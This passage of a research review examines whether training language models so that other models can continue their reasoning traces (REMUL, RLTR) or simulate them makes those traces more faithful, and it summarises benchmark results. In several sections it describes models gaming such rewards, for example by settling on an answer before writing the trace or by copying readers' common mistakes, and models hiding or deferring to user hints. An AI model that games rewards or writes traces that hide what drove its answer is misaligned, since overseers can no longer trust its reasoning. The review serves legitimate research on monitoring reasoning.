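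Zhao and colleagues did not train for transfer, so their results don't show that RLTR would fail, but they illustrate why fluent or usable traces can't replace a test on new problems. In the maze experiments, by contrast, models trained on mismatched traces did well on unfamiliar mazes, which shows that a model can generalise with traces no reader could use.

### A better test of generalisation

Researchers disagree about how far the gains from ordinary reinforcement learning carry over to other tasks. Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Barriers*, found large gains on tasks similar to the training data, but gains on other tasks were inconsistent and could vanish where the reasoning followed different patterns. *REASONING GYM* (2025) trains models on one category of puzzle, tests them on others, and reports gains well beyond the training category. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning*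 (2026) recommends testing across families of tasks, because a model that improves at mathematics may still fail at scientific diagnosis or legal analysis.

A theoretical study, *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), offers one reason for the mixed results. Under its simplifying assumptions, training removes those of a model's existing strategies that fail on the training problems and preserves the model's earlier preferences among the rest. Whether the gains carry over then depends on whether the new task needs one of the remaining strategies.

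Under RLTR, a strategy must also suit the reader, which could help or hurt generalisation. For example, a model can count the multiples of 3 or 5 up to 100 by listing them or by using the formula that subtracts the overlap. If a weak reader is better at continuing lists, transfer training will favour listing, which works up to 100 but not up to a million. Training will prepare the writer better for large numbers if the reader is better at using the formula.

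A suitable design exists in *MindTopo* (2026), a set of tests of spatial reasoning. Its researchers trained five versions of a model, each on four kinds of task, and tested each version on the kind it had not seen. The same could be done with RLTR and RLVR, over several training runs and with the controls for leakage and denser rewards. The quantity of interest is

extra generalisation = (RLTR − RLVR on unseen kinds of task) − (RLTR − RLVR on familiar kinds)

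If RLTR leads by 3 points on unseen tasks and by 1 point on familiar ones, its extra generalisation is 2 points, and the method does more than speed up learning. If it leads by 1 point on both, it is a better training method, but its advantage is no greater on unfamiliar problems. With MATH-500 as the familiar task, the published accuracy figures give extra generalisation of +2.4 points on AIME, +1.8 on GSM8K, +1.0 on GPQA and −0.1 on AMC. These results are encouraging, but they come from one training run per method and mostly from mathematics. RLTR would also have to beat training in which a copy of the writer finishes the prefixes before the gain could be credited to transferability itself.

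## Whether training for transfer makes traces more faithful

Lee and colleagues did not check whether the model they trained relied on its own traces, but Sivakumaran and colleagues did. They rewarded a writer when readers reached its answer from part of its trace, then gave the writer hint tests and measured its area over the curve (AOC), which is larger when the answer settles later in the trace. Neither test was part of the reward, so better scores would be evidence that making traces easier to continue also makes them more faithful.

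### How REMUL works

The method is called Reasoning Execution by Multiple Listeners, or REMUL. The writers were Alibaba's Qwen3-14B and Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-plus, and the training data was 1,250 questions from five kinds of puzzle in BIG-Bench Hard. The first stage works as follows:

1. The writer produces five responses to a question, each with a trace and an answer a.
2. A program cuts each trace after 25%, 50% and 75% of its lines.
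3. Three readers (Qwen3-14B, Phi-4-reasoning-plus and Ministral-3-14B-Reasoning) continue from each prefix to an answer of their own.
4. The writer earns a point for every reader's answer that matches its own.
5. The update makes the higher-scoring responses more likely.

If aᵢⱼ is the answer of reader i from prefix j, the reward is

r_match = Σᵢ Σⱼ 1[aᵢⱼ = a]

The maximum is 9, and the reward doesn't depend on whether the answer is correct.

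A second stage is meant to restore accuracy. It trains a small set of added weights on the correct answers, using the loss

L_ans = −Σₖ log p(yₖ | x, y₍<ₖ₎), summed over the tokens of the final answer

Here x is the question and y₍<ₖ₎ is everything before token k, including the trace. The trace's tokens don't count towards the loss, so this stage doesn't directly push the model to write different reasoning. The added weights are then merged into the writer, which works alone afterwards.

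### What the training changed

Sivakumaran and colleagues tested the writers on four benchmarks: BIG-Bench Extra Hard (BBEH), ZebraLogic puzzles, murder mysteries from MuSR, and FOLIO, in which the model judges whether a conclusion follows from a set of premises. The table gives the average change from the untrained model, in percentage points. Hint mention is the share of changed answers whose trace mentions the hint.

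| Training | Qwen3: accuracy | Qwen3: hint mention | Phi-4: accuracy | Phi-4: hint mention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching reward only | −3.2 | +4.1 | −2.2 | +3.7 |
| Correct answers only | +2.8 | −2.3 | +3.1 | −1.4 |
| Both in one reward | −1.5 | −2.2 | −0.9 | −0.4 |
| REMUL (both stages) | +1.8 | +2.5 | +1.5 | +2.5 |
| Hint mention only | −4.9 | +12.6 | −4.2 | +9.0 |

The matching reward alone made both writers more open about hints but less accurate. REMUL kept more than half of the gain in openness and improved accuracy too.

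The next table gives Qwen3-14B's AOC for two tests, cutting the trace short and inserting a mistake.

| Test and training | BBEH | ZebraLogic | MuSR | FOLIO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut short, untrained | 0.580 | 0.520 | 0.332 | 0.284 |
| Cut short, matching only | 0.665 | 0.587 | 0.330 | 0.350 |
| Cut short, REMUL | 0.626 | 0.566 | 0.325 | 0.332 |
| Cut short, hint mention only | 0.503 | 0.481 | 0.304 | 0.268 |
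| Mistake, untrained | 0.621 | 0.793 | 0.708 | 0.667 |
| Mistake, matching only | 0.672 | 0.838 | 0.731 | 0.714 |
| Mistake, REMUL | 0.661 | 0.826 | 0.722 | 0.703 |
| Mistake, hint mention only | 0.587 | 0.771 | 0.688 | 0.641 |

REMUL raised seven of the eight AOC figures and slightly lowered the other, MuSR with the trace cut short. The average rise was 0.033 when the trace was cut short and about 0.03 when it contained a mistake. Training directly on hint mention raised hint mention far more than REMUL did, but lowered all eight figures. A model can therefore learn to mention hints without relying more on its trace. The matching reward is more interesting because it improved scores on tests it didn't target.

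Legibility, as graded by another model, rose from 93.2% of the maximum to 94.7% with the matching reward alone and to 94.1% with REMUL. It fell to 91.1% when Qwen3-14B was trained only to give correct answers.

Two further experiments changed the readers and tested on BBEH and ZebraLogic. With three copies of Qwen3-14B as readers, hint mention rose by only 0.6 and 0.7 points, compared with 2.6 and 2.8 with three different models. Accuracy improved about as much in both cases. With one randomly chosen reader at a time, hint mention fell by 0.6 points on BBEH and rose by 1.2 on ZebraLogic, and accuracy fell on both. The first experiment resembles a control that Lee and colleagues did not include, in which the writer's own base model finishes the prefixes. It suggests that using different models as readers increases hint mention more than using copies of one model, but the differences are small.

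### Why matching and correctness conflict

Sivakumaran and colleagues first tried to combine the two goals in one reward:

r_bal = r_match + λ · 1[a = g]

where g is the correct answer and λ is the number of readers, here 3. Suppose one response to the counting problem answers 47 and five of the nine continuations agree, while another answers 53 and all nine agree. The first earns 5 + 3 = 8 and the second earns 9, so the update still favours the wrong answer.

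During training with this reward, matching improved slowly and correctness hardly improved. Lee and colleagues' method also adds two rewards together, but its rewards conflict less because both depend on the correct answer.

Separating the goals worked better, though the second stage may undo some of the first stage's gains. If a trace leads to 53 and the correct answer is 47, the answer loss trains the model to write 47 after reasoning that supports 53, which would weaken the connection between trace and answer. The results fit this explanation. Between the first stage and the finished model, Qwen3-14B's average hint mention fell from 69.9% to 68.4%, and its average AOC fell on both tests.

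The training data also mattered. When Sivakumaran and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B on FOLIO's own training questions, accuracy on FOLIO rose from 75.3% to 83.0%, but hint mention fell from 63.0% to 61.3%. Training on the BIG-Bench puzzles raised FOLIO accuracy only to 77.3%, but raised hint mention to 64.6%.

### How much the hint results can bear

BBEH has only 120 questions, and the hint-mention rate includes only those on which the hint changed the answer. For Qwen3-14B, the rate rose from 56.7% (34 of 60) to 59.3% (35 of 59). With the matching reward alone, it was 61.8% (34 of 55). In that case, the number of traces that mentioned the hint stayed at 34, and the rate rose because the hint changed fewer answers.

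ZebraLogic is more informative, with 1,247 changed answers before REMUL training and 1,261 after. The share of these whose traces mention the hint rose from 67.3% to 70.1%, which is about 1.5 standard errors if we treat the two sets of cases as independent. That rise alone could be chance. The share rose on all four benchmarks for both writers, which is some evidence against chance, but Sivakumaran and colleagues report no repeated training runs.

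The hint test is itself flawed because its program searches for phrases such as "you think", "I agree" and "hint", and so counts a trace that mentions the hint only to reject it. Young's results for the professor hint show how far phrase searches can differ from a judge's assessment of whether the answer depended on the hint.

The printed prompt also gives the correct answer as the hint, which seems inconsistent with the number of changed answers. Without a hint, Qwen3-14B got about 50 of FOLIO's 202 questions wrong, so if the hint was always correct, at most those 50 answers could have moved towards it. But 100 answers changed. Either at least half of them changed for some other reason, perhaps randomness in the model's output, or the hints were not always correct. It is therefore unclear how many of these answers were influenced by a hint, and so how many traces should have mentioned one.

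The trained model may also mention users' opinions more because it defers to them more. Its rate of changing its answer to agree with a user rose from 38.6% to 41.8%.

### How much the AOC results can bear

Sivakumaran and colleagues say they measured accuracy at each cut, not agreement with the writer's final answer, so their AOC can grow just because a model becomes less accurate. The matching reward alone lowered accuracy, so this could explain part of its gain. It doesn't explain REMUL's gain well, because REMUL made Qwen3-14B more accurate on three benchmarks and left its accuracy unchanged on MuSR.

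It is also not entirely clear what the curve includes. An AOC of 0.580 on BBEH implies an average accuracy of 42% across the cuts, but the untrained model scored only 31.3% with its full trace. Perhaps forced answers were more accurate than the model's usual ones, or perhaps the curve covers only some of the questions.

Shorter traces could also raise the AOC without changing how much the model relies on them. Suppose a trace has ten steps, and the answer settles after the sixth while the last four only check it. If the model learns to omit two of the checks, the answer settles 75% of the way through instead of 60%, although the model uses the same six steps to reach it. REMUL shortened Qwen3-14B's responses by 5.9% on BBEH, 8.0% on FOLIO and 0.8% on ZebraLogic, and phrases such as "wait" and "hold on" became less common.

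If all the missing text had come after the answer settled, the shortening could account for up to 0.036 of the 0.046 gain on BBEH and 0.025 of the 0.048 gain on FOLIO. On ZebraLogic, it could account for only 0.004 of the 0.046 gain. The ZebraLogic result is therefore the truncation test's best evidence that the model came to depend on more of its trace.

### Letting readers finish early while needing the whole trace

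The matching reward and the truncation test seem to favor opposite kinds of traces. The reward is highest when readers can reach the writer's answer from the first quarter of the trace, while a high AOC means the writer itself can't answer until late in the trace.

REMUL lets readers reason from the prefix for as long as they need, but the truncation test forces the writer to answer immediately. Suppose the counting trace begins "Count the multiples of 3, add the multiples of 5, then subtract the multiples of 15." Any competent reader can carry out this plan and reach 47. The writer, answering at once, still has to do all the arithmetic internally and may get it wrong. It can therefore get the reward for a clear plan and still have a high AOC.

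The two would conflict if the writer learned to state its answer early. Readers could then copy it, which would earn the writer nine points but lower its AOC. REMUL doesn't remove stated answers from the prefixes, so the writer could have learned to do this. AOC rose on three benchmarks, which suggests that stating the answer early did not become its main strategy, at least for Qwen3-14B. Sivakumaran and colleagues could confirm this by reporting where answers first appear.

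### Earning the reward without relying on the text

The matching reward depends on the text, the readers and the writer's answer, so a writer that settles on an answer before writing the trace can still earn it. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, distinguish a trace that is sufficient to determine the answer from one that is necessary because the writer's answer depends on it. The writer that recalled 47 and then wrote out a valid derivation would produce a trace that is sufficient but not necessary, and it would earn nine points from readers that followed the derivation.

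A writer could also earn a high reward by choosing the answer the readers would give most often anyway. Suppose that, given only the question, the readers answer 53 in 70% of attempts and 47 in 30%. A writer that answers 53 and fills its trace with empty remarks can expect 6.3 matches out of nine, whereas one that answers 47 can expect 2.7. Training would push the writer towards the readers' common mistakes, which may be one reason the matching reward lowered accuracy. The risk is greater because each writer's original version was also one of its readers. Subtracting from the reward the rate at which readers reach the writer's answer without a prefix would remove this incentive.

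The tests on the writer suggest that it did not rely heavily on these strategies. If Qwen3-14B had come to rely on recall or on the answers the readers tended to give, it should have become less sensitive to mistakes in its trace, but it became more sensitive on all four benchmarks.

### A second study that rewarded a reader's success

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, provide more support for the link. They use one measure for the writer and another for a reader. For the writer, they cut the trace at each token k and find the probability pₖ that it gives its final answer:

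causal importance = (1/T) · Σₖ JS(pₖ, p_T)

where T is the length of the trace and JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is zero when two probabilities are equal and grows as they differ. A writer that has decided before it starts scores close to zero.

They use GPT-4o-mini as the reader. They remove the answer from the trace and ask the reader to solve the problem twice, once with the question and once with only the trace. The trace counts as sufficient if both attempts give the same answer. Unlike the transfer tests described earlier, this test withholds the question in one attempt and doesn't require the reader to agree with the writer.

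When Yu and colleagues added a reward for sufficiency to the usual reward for correct answers, the causal importance of the writer's trace generally rose too. Rewarding causal importance instead generally raised sufficiency. Accuracy stayed about the same in both cases. Because a writer could score well on sufficiency by copying the question into its trace, they repeated the measurement after deleting paraphrases of the question, and the gains remained.

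This complements REMUL because the reward and the outcome again come from different models. The likely explanation is that intermediate results help any model that reads them, including the one that wrote them. In one task, the model had to apply a series of operations to a grid of numbers. After ordinary RLVR, it tended to restate the instructions without showing the grid at each stage. In a related experiment, Yu and colleagues first trained the model on a few dozen worked examples, and it then wrote out each intermediate grid.

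### Training directly for faithfulness

Transfer is an indirect way to improve faithfulness. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, reward traces that help an observer predict what the writer would do if the question changed:

1. The model answers a question with a cue, such as a user's opinion, and again without it.
2. A second model, the simulator, reads the question with the cue, the trace and the answer. It predicts the answer that the first model gave without the cue.
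3. If the prediction is wrong, the first model rewrites its trace, usually to state the cue's influence outright. It has up to ten attempts to produce a trace from which the simulator predicts correctly.
4. Training makes the successful traces more likely and the misleading ones less likely.

In one example, a user asks whether it was wrong to eat her husband's doughnut and says she thinks it wasn't. Before training, GPT-OSS-120B agreed with her without saying her opinion had influenced it. After training, it reasoned that eating the doughnut was inconsiderate, wrote that it would adjust its response to her view, and still agreed with her. The training made this deference visible but was not designed to remove it.

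The gains were much larger than REMUL's. On four datasets, the simulator's g-mean, which balances detecting influenced answers against avoiding false alarms, rose by 31 to 48 points. On one dataset, the share of influenced answers the simulator detected rose from 12% to 87%, with a false-alarm rate below 3%. But this method directly rewards the model for disclosing cues, as Sivakumaran and colleagues' training on hint mention did, so its gains aren't comparable with REMUL's. Hase and Potts did find improvement on cues and datasets not used in training.

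The improvement was only about 2 points when the changed questions were more varied, such as asking for the least of something instead of the most. On two of four datasets, it came from more consistent answers, not better traces. The gain was also only 4 points, from 53% to 57%, for cues that argued against an option. Hase and Potts saw no transfer between training on cues and training on varied questions. Accuracy usually fell by one or two points.

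Jia and colleagues keep the reward the same but change how the model learns from it. One version stops the training update from strengthening the direct connections between the answer and the question. In the counting problem, the model would learn to get 47 from the 33, 20 and 6 in its trace rather than directly from the question. They report that such changes made shortcuts more visible in traces and, in some settings, made models less likely to follow wrong hints. This approach addresses the model's reliance on its trace more directly than a reader's success does, but it requires access to the model's internal connections during training.

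Basu and Chakraborty propose rewarding a model whenever deleting a random step changes its answer. That could also reward fragility, since a model that checks its work or can fill in a missing step would get less reward. They tried it on 200 problems with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and compared methods by average reward, which is weak evidence of faithfulness when the methods reward different things.

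### Does ordinary reinforcement learning make traces less faithful?

Basu and Chakraborty write that RLVR lowers faithfulness by 10 to 14 points while maintaining accuracy. The figures come from Han, Lee and Do (2026), in *RFEval*, who compared published versions of two 7-billion-parameter models:

| Training | MiMo-7B | Olmo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 59.3% | 65.9% |
| Supervised examples only | 60.1% | 61.4% |
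| RLVR only | 58.7% | – |
| Supervised examples, then RLVR | 46.3% | 50.9% |

The drops of 13.7 and 10.5 points occurred when RLVR followed supervised training. MiMo-7B trained with RLVR but without the supervised stage scored only 0.6 points below the base model. The claim therefore rests on two models and one order of training, which doesn't establish a general effect of RLVR.

The answer also depends on how Han and colleagues define faithfulness. They start the model's trace with flawed reasoning for a different conclusion from the one it reached on its own, then let it continue. To count as faithful, the model must keep its reasoning and answer consistent, or explain any change of position, both with and without the planted text. The planted text must also change the conclusion of its reasoning or its answer. A model therefore fails even if it spots the flaw, says so and returns to its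 original answer. Li and Goyal found that reinforcement learning makes models better at recovering from misleading text, so part of the fall in faithfulness might reflect better recovery. But the most common failure across Han and colleagues' main set of models was inconsistency after the planted text, which includes changing course without explanation. For someone reading the trace, that is a more serious problem than a model recovering from the flaw.

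Other results are mixed. In Sivakumaran and colleagues' experiments, training only for correct answers lowered hint mention by 2.3 and 1.4 points and reduced AOC on all four benchmarks. In Basu and Chakraborty's deletion tests, by contrast, the models they classify as trained by reinforcement learning scored highest, though both the scores and the classification are doubtful. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) reports that rewarding only the outcome worsens unfaithful steps in traces with correct answers, and *FaithRL* (Gui, Li and colleagues, 2026) penalises unsupported steps during training. These two studies mainly address whether the evidence supports a step, rather than whether the step led to the answer.

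In the broadest comparison, Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B separately on 40 kinds of task. Causal importance fell on 19 of them and sufficiency on 17. Both rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. On tasks where both ended up low, a model trained to answer without a trace did about as well as one trained with a trace. On the other tasks, the model trained with a trace scored 18 points higher on average. RLVR therefore seems most likely to produce traces the model doesn't use when the model can learn the task without them.
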